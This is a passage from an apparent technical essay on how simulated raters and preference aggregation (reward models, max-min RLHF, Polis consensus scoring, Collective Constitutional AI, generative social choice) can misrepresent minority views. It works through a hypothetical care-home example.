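Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that an unrestricted reward model reproduces the vote share on every pair in its training data. They call this majority voting, which is a little misleading because a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce very different gaps in reward between the two responses. At this stage, the size of the minority can still be recovered from the reward model.

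A reward model trained on pooled ratings does not distinguish between groups of raters. Li and colleagues show that when two groups disagree, such a model misrepresents the smaller one more. Suppose the real chance of preferring A is 55% in group M and 20% in the smaller group N. With real raters, the model predicts 44.5% for everybody, which is 10.5 percentage points too low for M and 24.5 too high for N. With simulated raters, it predicts 70%, which is 15 points too high for M and 50 too high for N.

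*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often collapse several ratings of a pair into one majority label before fitting a model, which also discards the size of the majority. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on such labels get the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not the raters agreed. In this kind of pipeline, a simulation that exaggerates a majority does no extra harm as long as it gets the winner right.

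Some developers also drop or downweight comparisons that raters disagree on, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. This could make simulated data look better than real data. A filter requiring 60% agreement would discard the real care-home comparison, where 55.5% prefer B, and keep the simulated one, where 70% prefer A.

### How optimisation magnifies the gap

In the last step, developers reward the assistant for high-scoring responses and penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new response probabilities, multiplied by a penalty $\beta$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy (the probability of each response before this training), the best possible policy is

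$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the log-odds reward gives, for two responses,

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, a penalty of 1 produces an assistant that gives A exactly as often as raters chose it. With a penalty of 0.1, the assistant's odds of giving A are the raters' odds of choosing it, raised to the tenth power. That penalty is realistic, since Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used it in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same policy without fitting a separate reward model.

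The table shows the 0.1 penalty applied to the real public and to two simulators. One simulator has the ten-point default shift described earlier and otherwise keeps almost all the disagreement. The other gives every persona its group's most common answer.

| Raters | Share choosing A | Reward gap | How often the assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 44.5% | −0.22 | 10% |
| Simulator with a ten-point default shift | 54.5% | +0.18 | 86% |
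| Simulator with unanimous groups | 70% | +0.85 | Over 99.9% |

In the second row, a small error makes the assistant give A about 86% of the time instead of 10%.

Simulated raters distort the assistant's behaviour much less on lopsided questions, because strong optimisation makes the outcome depend mainly on which response most raters prefer. If 60% of real people prefer a response, the optimised assistant already gives it 98% of the time, so a simulator that reports 90% can raise that figure only slightly.

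The result in the first row isn't very pluralistic either, since 445 people prefer an answer that the assistant gives only a tenth of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplification of majority views "preference collapse". It happens even with perfect human data, so simulated raters aren't the cause, but they can determine whose preferences it erases.

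These figures assume that training runs to completion and that the reward model can give every response its own score. In practice, training stops earlier, and the model can't score every response separately because it has to judge prompts and responses that nobody rated. Generalisation may reduce the error on one question, but it could also spread the error to others, for example by raising the score of any advice that puts the asker first. The percentages in the table are calculated, and no experiment has measured them.

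### More than two candidates

Suppose a third response, C, suggests trying paid help at home for six months before deciding. The 445 people who prefer A to B all rank the responses A, C, B. Of the other 555, 390 rank them B, C, A, and 165 rank them C, B, A. Those 165 include 105 people in group M and 60 in group N.

With several candidates, Bradley–Terry fitting is closely related to a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century mathematician. A response's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival:

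$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb E_{y'}\bigl[P(y\succ y')\bigr].$$

Halpern and colleagues set out the proof that the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate, given unlimited comparisons and a free choice of reward for each response. At the best fit, the rewards predict each response's actual average win rate. A higher reward always predicts a higher average win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

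The simulator again gives each persona its group's most common choice for every pair of options. In group M, 55% prefer A to C and 70% prefer C to B, so every simulated member ranks the options A, C, B. In group N, 80% prefer C to A and 60% prefer B to C, so every simulated member ranks them B, C, A.

| Response | Average win rate, real public | Average win rate, simulated public |
|---|---|---|
| A: the asker's needs first | 44.5% | 70% |
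| B: the duty to the parent first | 47.3% | 30% |
| C: try help at home | 58.3% | 50% |

C wins among the real public, although it has the fewest first choices. Borda scoring tends to favour a response that most people find acceptable over one that some people love and others strongly oppose. Critics complain that this rewards blandness, and for some questions they are probably right. But developers who use simulated raters never get to debate this, because C loses in the simulated comparisons. With the same penalty of 0.1 and a neutral starting policy, the assistant would give C about 93% of the time after training on real comparisons and less than 1% of the time after training on simulated ones.

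C loses because neither group's typical member likes it best. The 165 people who do are a scattered minority, and the simulator replaces them with people who prefer A or B. Collapsing the votes into majority labels first wouldn't help. The procedure would then be the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins, and it would still pick C for the real public and A for the simulated one.

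A response's Borda score also depends on which other responses it is compared with. If most of the candidates are paraphrases of a single answer, every other response's score mainly reflects how it compares with that answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises naturally with language models, whose samples often cluster around a few ways of answering. Changing the mix of candidates can therefore change the reward even when nobody's preferences have changed.

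### Separate rewards for separate groups

One way to protect group N is to stop pooling its answers with M's. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model for each person or cluster of similar people. All the models share one representation of the responses, and each applies its own small set of weights to that representation. The method can learn the representation from everybody's data, which helps when each person has made only a few comparisons.

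It also assumes that people's weights vary in every direction the representation allows. Simulated populations may violate this assumption, since the simulated Europeans described earlier had only about half as many independent directions of opinion as real Europeans. This could make clustering look more successful, because simulated raters who answer almost entirely by group label will form neat clusters that match the labels.

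Once the groups have their own rewards, a developer still has to combine them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward can represent conflicting groups, and trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_g(y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The rule needs a zero point for each group's rewards, because comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards. One reasonable choice is to measure each group's gain over the neutral starting policy. Any move towards A then hurts N and any move towards B hurts M, so the assistant keeps giving each answer half the time. This is much better for N than the pooled simulated reward, under which the assistant almost never gave the answer that most of N prefers.

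The result depends on the choice of zero point. If each group's less-liked answer counts as zero instead, then with real comparisons the assistant gives A about 87% of the time. Group M is so evenly split that its reward gap is only 0.20, so it has little to gain from any policy. M therefore counts as the "worst-off" group, which the rule favours.

Max–min protects N only as a bloc. Every simulated member of M chose A, so M's reward model learns that M is unanimous. The log-odds then have no finite value, and the reward gap between A and B keeps growing until training stops or some other constraint limits it. The same happens for N, in favor of B. Dividing the simulated answers by group cannot recover the preferences of the 315 people in M who prefer B or the 60 in N who prefer A, because the simulator misreported all 375 of them.

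If the developers instead gave each group its own assistant, M's would give A almost every time. Real data would not have made it very balanced either, since at a penalty of 0.1 a 55% majority becomes an 88% share of responses. But the developers could see from the small real gap that M is divided and have the assistant present both cases, which the simulated gap gives them no reason to do.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues avoid predefined groups because annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They train a small collection of reward functions to satisfy what they call pairwise calibration: for each pair of responses A and B, the share of functions that score A higher must match the share of annotators who prefer A. On the order of $1/\varepsilon$ functions are enough for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, but finding a perfectly calibrated collection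 is computationally intractable in general. The collection also can't be used to identify who holds which view, because many different populations produce the same vote shares.

With real care-home data, functions that rank A first would carry 44.5% of the weight. With simulated data, they would carry 70%, and the calibration would be perfect. The comparison below assumes that the assistant picks a function at random by weight and gives the answer that function ranks first.

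| Procedure | Gives A, real raters | Gives A, simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, penalty of 1 | 44.5% | 70% |
| Pooled reward, penalty of 0.1 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| Max–min over groups, gains over a neutral start | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise-calibrated collection, sampled by weight | 44.5% | 70% |

A procedure that preserves vote shares leaves the simulator's error uncorrected but doesn't amplify it, which makes it safer than strong optimisation of a pooled reward. Max–min gives the same result in both columns because it ignores group size and, with this zero point, how divided the groups are.

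### What experiments have found

Very few experiments go as far as training a model on simulated preferences. Jian and colleagues ran the closest large comparison. They trained five open models, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, and on a GPT-annotated counterpart. They ran the training once with DPO and once with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model.

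The trained models then answered 160 World Values Survey questions as simulated people from 59 countries, each described by country and two other attributes, such as age and education. Jian and colleagues measured how closely the simulated answers matched the real distribution of answers for each kind of person, and how much that accuracy varied across countries.

In most of the paired comparisons, the model trained on human labels was at least as accurate as the one trained on GPT labels. Human labels also often gave a better balance between countries, though sometimes GPT labels did. Neither kind of label reliably improved the balance over the starting model, and most of the trained models were no more accurate than it was.

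This modestly supports using human labels. It is weaker evidence about simulated populations, because the GPT annotator was not simulating a varied set of people. It also bears only indirectly on the care-home problem, because Jian and colleagues tested whether a model could imitate a country's survey answers. An assistant could do that badly and still give advice that people in the country like.

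The human labels in the comparison were not very representative either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists only 115 annotators for HH-RLHF's roughly 169,000 comparisons, so it would have been surprising if a model trained on their labels had represented 59 countries evenly. The result shows that human labels do not automatically bring balance, but it leaves open whether labels from a representative sample would.

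*PLURAL* (2026) comes closer to testing personas. It compares preference data built from real survey answers with data built from about 1,300 ready-made synthetic personas related to India. The persona data reduced the trained model's error on values by 7%, less than half the 18.1% reduction from the same amount of survey-based data. Language models wrote the responses in both data sets, and the difference came from whether real answers determined the preferences.

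Evidence from annotation helps explain why personas might add so little. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tried to imitate individual experts by giving models the experts' writing and doctoral dissertations. The labels hardly varied between expert personas but varied much more between models from different companies, so the study used six models from six providers instead.

A panel of several models may be good at locating contested comparisons, which helps a developer decide where to buy human labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that models disagree with each other much more on texts that also divide human coders. A panel is less useful for measuring how contested the comparisons are. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that language models compress that disagreement. On safety questions, *Understanding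 Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of model annotators conflict on 10% to 20% of examples, and cites earlier work in which human annotators disagreed more.

There is also no reason to expect six models to split in the same proportions as the public. If four models choose A and two choose B, that doesn't mean two-thirds of people prefer A.

### When the candidates are too similar

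Replacing the simulated raters with real people solves only part of the problem, because people can only choose among the responses they see. Suppose the question is about duty to parents and both candidates are versions of answer A. A rater who would have preferred answer B has to choose by tone or length, so the reward model learns that rater's preferences about style instead of their opinion about duty to parents.

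Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. They recruited 15,000 people through YouGov, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. The researchers chose three of the responses to differ in values, two from opposite ends of a scale and one balanced. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

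The scales came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). People in every country varied widely on both. The 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English were almost all secular and in favour of self-expression, and only 41% of the human preference scores fell within the models' range.

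Sampling one model several times hardly helped. On average, a set of four responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature had no consistent effect, since more random word choices don't necessarily express different values.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The chance that the set included a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the chance that it included a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%.

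They then trained models to favour each end of each scale, using three sets of candidates: samples from one model, samples from 21 models, and the deliberately varied sets. With either set of ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. They won roughly 70% to 90% of the time with the varied candidates, so asking one model for variety was more useful than sampling 21 models independently.

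A GPT-4o judge, not the human participants, provided the labels in this training experiment. The judge picked whichever response better matched a named value, and the same judge scored the finished models. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the candidates, but it means the "raters" applied one fixed value every time. Real people with mixed feelings would probably have produced smaller gains.

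Zhang and colleagues later used varied candidate responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can estimate how divided people are over a given set of responses. Most older datasets have one rater per prompt, so researchers can't tell whether people would mostly agree or split evenly.

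The choice of candidates affects the trained policy as well as the ratings, because the formula for the policy includes the starting probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives answer B only 1% of the time. Even if the developers learn the correct reward gap from real people, training with a penalty of 0.1 raises B to only about 8%. The same gap would raise B to 90% if the starting model gave it 50% of the time.

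Asking people to pick a winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority, and a single-winner rule would have kept only one. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent random answers at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. The study shows that people often find several responses acceptable, which forced choices cannot record, but it provides much less evidence about whether shared cultural outlooks explain the pattern.

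### Unreliable human raters

Defenders of simulated raters can reply that human labels are also poor. Ghafouri and colleagues make the best-documented case for this, drawing on sixty years of survey research. They argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

Two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, include people who rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and the harm of an equivalent request at 0. Across pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

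These errors do not simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographics, ideology and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to avoid recruiting unreliable annotators.

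The 18.6% figure shows that the majority depends on who is in the sample, but not that the filtered majority is correct. Part of the link between consistency and severity may be mechanical, because someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent. Sincere people with finely balanced views also tend to look less consistent than people with extreme ones. The consistency test used only seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

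Their findings justify some scepticism about human labels as a standard. If a simulated rater disagrees with one label from one person, the person may have made the mistake. The findings also weaken the case for paying people to rate exchanges such as greetings, where there may be no preference to measure. When one response is plainly wrong or incoherent, having diverse human raters adds little, so a model that reliably spots the fault might do as well as they would.

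Human inconsistency doesn't justify replacing people with simulated raters on contested questions, because it affects the result differently from flattening. Suppose one in five of the 1,000 real raters, chosen at random, accidentally selects the answer they don't prefer about the care home. The expected share for A rises from 44.5% to 46.7%, and B still wins. Random mistakes pull a vote towards 50%, but they don't push it past 50% unless people make them more than half the time. After training with a penalty of 0.1, the assistant would give A 21% of the time instead of 10%. When trained on the simulated public, it gives A almost always.

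Mistakes that favour one side are more dangerous, and Ghafouri and colleagues found such a bias. A shift of just over 5.5 percentage points towards A would reverse the real care-home vote too, so developers can't use human labels to decide a vote this close without some check on their quality. They can do part of that check without any outside standard, by asking the same people the same question again. Repeating the question doesn't help detect a flattened population, because the simulator that makes both groups unanimous would give the same 1,000 answers every time, including the 375 wrong ones.

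## Drafting a constitution from simulated public input

A constitution lets developers replace many separate judgements with a short list of principles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training an assistant on written principles, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices then train a reward model, as human raters' choices would. Members of the public help choose the principles but never see the responses, so a mistake about public support for one principle affects every comparison the grader makes with it.

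### How 1,002 Americans wrote one

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and an Anthropic blog post of the same name lists the judgement calls behind it.

The organisers recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography. Recruits also had to say that they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter drew many nonsensical responses. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That seems optimistic, because many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it with their family.

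Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers seeded it with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not meet, such as giving the model up-to-date news. This left 275 statements. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these decisions were debatable. The moderators rejected one statement that would have barred people with criminal records from using AI because they considered it a rule about the product, not the model's values.

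Polis then sorted the participants into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, defines these in *Opinion Groups* as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map with a standard clustering method, without using demographics. The Americans fell into two groups, with 708 and 386 members in the raw data, which included some participants whom the organisers later excluded.

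To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement $s$ and a set of opinion groups $G$, it multiplies the groups' approval rates:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the same score under a slightly different name and explains how to estimate each probability. The simple estimate is the number of "agree" votes in the group divided by all its votes on the statement. Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes prevents extreme estimates when few people have voted, and gives 0.5 when nobody has.

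Multiplying the groups' support rates gives each group nearly a veto. If everyone in one group agrees but only 10% of the other does, the score is 0.10, however large the first group is. If 80% of each group agrees, the score is 0.64.

The organisers worked down the public's list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, to keep the training comparable. This put the cut-off for entering the constitution at 0.723, which was not chosen as a standard of consensus. With two groups, 0.723 means about 85% support in each, or unanimity in one and 72% in the other.

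Finally, the organisers merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The constitution had 75 principles, and roughly half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's.

### What the constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two small models in the same way, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which only the public's constitution specifically addresses.

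The public model's answers to opinion surveys were also two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, as the public's wish for impartiality would suggest. People evidently don't always want an assistant that answers as they would, so a persona that accurately imitates someone's opinions may still poorly predict the rules that person would choose for a chatbot.

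Single principles seem to have had visible effects. The public model, whose principles included "Choose the response that is least scary", refused to tell a "very scary story about death", while the other model wrote one. Such examples are suggestive at best. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles. Both models were also trained on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake. Researchers can therefore calculate how simulated votes would change a constitution, but they have no good estimate of how much that would change the assistant's behaviour.

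*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is about right for a scattered minority, but a minority that forms its own opinion group can keep a principle out. Suppose 140 of 1,000 people oppose a principle and everyone else agrees with it. If the opponents make up 14% of each of two groups, the score is $0.86^2=0.74$ and the principle goes in. If they form a third group of their own, the score is close to 0. The process gives minorities only the power to block. A principle that matters a great deal to 5% of people has no chance of entering, even if everyone else is indifferent to it.

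### Letting personas write the proposals

Suppose a developer runs this process again but has personas write the statements and real people vote on them. Bad proposals would do little harm because voters could reject them. The real participants in the original process wrote plenty of bad proposals, including one that AI should be an ordained minister. A missing proposal is more serious because nobody can vote for it.

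A committee, or a model imitating an average citizen, might not have thought of some of the principles that survived the real vote. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes principles that favour the response with "the least jealousy towards humans" and the one that is "more convenient". It also includes a principle against responses that users could lead astray with tricks, such as pretending the model is in training, and others in favour of flexibility towards people with disabilities. A persona made from age, gender, income and region contains no information about disability, so the subject would come up in a simulation only by chance.

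Someone in the real process proposed that "AI should not give advice," which is almost exactly what the 40 people in the care-home example wanted. The proposal failed because too few participants agreed. The 40 would also lose a vote of 1,000 people, but the organisers would at least know that the view existed and how many people held it, whereas the view might never appear in a simulated population.

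Huang and colleagues used only real participants, so it is uncertain how much variety personas would lose at this step. The earlier experiments on candidate responses give some reason for concern, because asking one model for several varied responses at once produced a wider range of values than sampling it repeatedly. A developer who needs simulated proposals would probably do better to request a long, deliberately varied list than to ask 1,000 personas for one rule each.

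The number of proposals is also a poor measure of their variety. A thousand personas will write a thousand statements, but only a few dozen ideas may remain after the organisers remove duplicates. In Anthropic's real data, removing duplicates stopped popular ideas from gaining extra weight, but Anthropic thought that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

### Letting personas vote

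Now let the personas vote as well. Put the two care-home answers on Polis as principles, and suppose that each of the 1,000 people agrees with the principle behind the answer they prefer and disagrees with the other. Treat M and N as the opinion groups for the moment. With real votes, principle A scores

$$\text{GAC}(A)=0.55\times0.20=0.11$$

and principle B scores

$$\text{GAC}(B)=0.45\times0.80=0.36.$$

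The simulator that gives everyone their group's most common answer makes M unanimous for A and N unanimous for B. Each principle then has no support at all in one group. Using the estimate that adds 1 and 2 to the counts, the scores are

$$\text{GAC}(A)=\frac{701}{702}\times\frac{1}{302}\approx0.0033,\qquad \text{GAC}(B)=\frac{1}{702}\times\frac{301}{302}\approx0.0014.$$

A now ranks first only because N has fewer members, so adding 1 to its zero supporters of A makes slightly more difference than adding 1 to M's zero supporters of B. Without the adjustment, both scores would be exactly 0. B actually has the support of 315 people in M and 240 in N, but the simulated votes make it look as if only one group supports it.

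B would have missed the 0.723 cut-off with real votes too. But a developer who saw the real scores would know that B had considerable support in both groups, and might look for a version that more of M could accept. The simulated scores make it look as if the two groups have nothing in common on the subject.

A more dangerous error occurs when a modest majority of each group supports a principle. Besides principles A and B, the table includes one that the assistant should mention the cost of care even if the user didn't ask, which 60% of each group supports, and one that it should be polite, which 95% of each group supports.

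| Principle | Real support in M | Real support in N | Score, real votes | Score, simulated votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the asker's needs first | 55% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| B: the duty to the parent first | 45% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.001 |
| Always mention the cost | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | Over 0.99 |
| Be polite | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Over 0.99 |

B and the principle about cost have the same real score, but in the simulation B's score falls almost to 0 and the cost principle's rises almost to 1. The simulator turns each group's majority into unanimity, so every principle with majority support in both groups looks like a consensus. The principle about cost would enter the constitution against the wishes of 400 people in 1,000. It also could not be ranked properly against the principle about politeness, because any difference between their scores would depend on how many simulated votes each received.

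Flattening does little harm to principles that nearly everyone supports, and these were common in the real process. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0, where everyone votes the same way, to 1, where votes for and against are equal. The median statement scored 0.25, or a split of about 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. A simulated public would probably get many of the same principles right. But public input is least necessary for these principles, because a developer could guess that people want an honest and respectful assistant.

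The wording of the ballot also affects the damage. Answer C, trying paid help at home first, lost the simulated head-to-head comparisons. If people instead approve of their two favourite answers out of three, everyone in both the real and simulated populations approves of C, which scores close to 1 in each. Asking personas what they can accept may therefore preserve a compromise that asking for their favourite would eliminate. This works only when the typical member of every group finds the compromise acceptable.

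### Opinion groups that copy the personas

The calculation so far treats M and N as the opinion groups, but Polis derives its groups from the votes. Real people's votes on other statements might divide them by something else, such as trust in technology. If supporters of A and B were spread evenly between those groups, each group would favour B by 55.5% to 44.5%, and B would score 0.31 to A's 0.20. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can change considerably with the choice of groups.

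When simulated voters are extreme, Polis can find only one division among them. Every member of group M votes identically on every statement, so they all occupy one point on the opinion map, and every member of group N occupies another. The two groups Polis reports are therefore the categories the developer wrote into the personas. The map would look cleaner than a map of real opinion, which might tempt a developer to trust it more.

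*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises Polis for relying on one division among voters, even when the voters are real. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually fixes the groups beforehand and scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Under this rule, the care home's statement B scores 0.45 and statement A scores 0.20 with real votes, but both score 0 with simulated votes.

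Their alternative scores a statement $x$ by taking each other statement $y$ in turn, separating the people who agree with $y$ from those who don't, and checking how much support $x$ has on both sides. The overall score is the average over every $y$, so it doesn't depend on a single set of groups. In one version, a statement scores well if the people who approve of it disagree with one another about many other things.

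This is a clear improvement for real votes, since it can reward a principle that unites people across several different divisions. It would do almost nothing for the extreme simulated public, where every statement either separates M from N or doesn't divide people at all, so averaging over hundreds of statements produces the same two groups again. Actual simulators leave somewhat more variety, but the simulated Europeans described earlier still had fewer unusual combinations of views than real Europeans, so a method that looks for cross-cutting agreement has less variation to use.

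### Predicting participants from their own words

Polis can only choose among statements that somebody has submitted. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model that can write new ones. The aim is a short slate of statements that represents different parts of the public in proportion to their size.

The method uses two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, the model is given a participant $i$ and a statement $\alpha$, and predicts $u_i(\alpha)$, how highly that person would rate the statement. In a generative query, the model is given a set of participants and a number $r$, and writes the statement whose $r$-th highest rating within the set is as high as possible. If $r$ is the size of the set, the model looks for a statement that even the least satisfied member can accept. If $r$ is 1, it only has to suit one person perfectly, and the others may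 not like the result.

These predictions have a stronger basis than those made from a demographic persona. Each participant is a real person who has written about the subject, and the model reads that text before predicting how the person would rate a new statement. The study of two-hour interviews found that this kind of personal material predicts people's answers better than demographics do. Organisers can also check a doubtful prediction by asking the participant, which they can't do with an invented persona.

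Fish and colleagues wanted the slate to satisfy a condition that they call balanced justified representation. With $n$ participants and $k$ statements, each statement on the slate represents about $n/k$ people. The condition fails if there is a coalition $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, a statement $\alpha$ and a rating $\theta$ such that

$$u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\quad\text{for every } i\in S,$$

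where $\omega(i)$ is the statement that represents person $i$. In words, a group large enough to deserve a statement must not have everyone stuck with something worse than a statement they could all have had.

In a slate of five statements for the care-home public, each statement represents 200 people. A slate with two statements in favour of A and three in favour of B satisfies the condition. A slate with four for A and one for B does not, because the four A statements would have to represent 800 people and only 445 prefer A. The other 355 prefer B, and they exceed the 200 people needed to claim another statement.

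The same lopsided slate passes with simulated votes. The simulation produces 700 supporters of A, so only 100 people appear to have the wrong statement, too few to claim a statement of their own. A developer could give a valid proof that the slate represents the simulated public fairly even though it fails the real one, because the proof applies only to the preferences used as input.

In a pilot, Fish and colleagues collected written opinions from 100 US residents on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and produced a slate of five statements. They then showed the slate to 100 different people, 93 of whom said that one of the statements captured their view "mostly" or "perfectly". This is encouraging, especially because real people judged the result, but it is a better measure of whether people found a statement they liked than of whether the slate represented views in proportion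 to their support. Nearly everyone could find a statement they like even if the slate gives too many statements to a minority view.

### How prediction errors weaken the guarantee

The original proof assumed that the model answers every query perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, allow for mistakes. They write $\beta$ for the largest gap between a predicted rating and the true rating $u_i(\alpha)$ that person $i$ gives statement $\alpha$. Their guarantee weakens as $\beta$ grows. If the model makes no errors in writing statements, a coalition can lose up to $2\beta$ rating levels without violating the guarantee.

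The 2 arises because an underestimate and an overestimate can add together. Suppose 200 people would all rate some statement 5 on a five-point scale, and predictions can be wrong by one level. The process may predict that they would rate it 4. It may then represent them with other statements that it also predicts they would rate 4, but that they would actually rate 3. According to the predictions, nobody has lost anything, but each person ends up two levels below what was possible.

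The process starts with the highest rating and works down. At each level, the model writes candidate statements and predicts who would rate them at least that highly. If enough people would, the best candidate joins the slate and the process removes the people that statement represents. Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a larger group can claim more words. Errors in writing the statements weaken the guarantee further, for example when the model overlooks a more popular statement. In their experiments, GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

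On a five-point scale, the guarantee weakens quickly as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta=1$, people who could have had a 5 may get a 3. With $\beta=2$, they may get a 1, the lowest rating, so every possible slate satisfies the weakened condition.

A low average error doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because $\beta$ depends on the single worst prediction. Suppose the care-home simulator rates statements for each person and gets 625 people exactly right. It mistakes the other 375 for supporters of the opposite view, predicting a 5 where they would give a 1. The average error is 1.5 levels, but $\beta$ is 4, so the guarantee permits a loss of 8 levels, which rules out nothing on a five-level scale.

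This standard is strict, because one badly mistaken prediction among 1,000 participants would make the guarantee meaningless, even though it is unlikely to ruin a slate. Counting the people the model gets wrong gives a more lenient standard. Suppose the model is completely wrong about $m$ people and exactly right about everyone else, and that both kinds of query use the same predictions. Any coalition of at least $n/k+m$ people still contains at least $n/k$ people whose ratings are correct, so the original condition protects it. If the model is wrong about one person, a coalition needs 201 members instead of 200.

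With 375 mistaken predictions, a group needs 575 members to be guaranteed protection. Only 555 people prefer B, so even B's whole majority would be too small. The simulator therefore makes too many errors for the guarantee to be useful, even under a standard that allows some errors.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their process, PROSE, on four datasets taken from drug reviews and a Polis discussion. It did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. These results are compatible with the worst-case calculation, which shows how bad a slate could be without breaking the guarantee, not how bad it will be. The calculation gives developers a reason to check predictions person by person, and especially to look for people whose predictions are badly wrong.

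### Using predictions to make a shortlist

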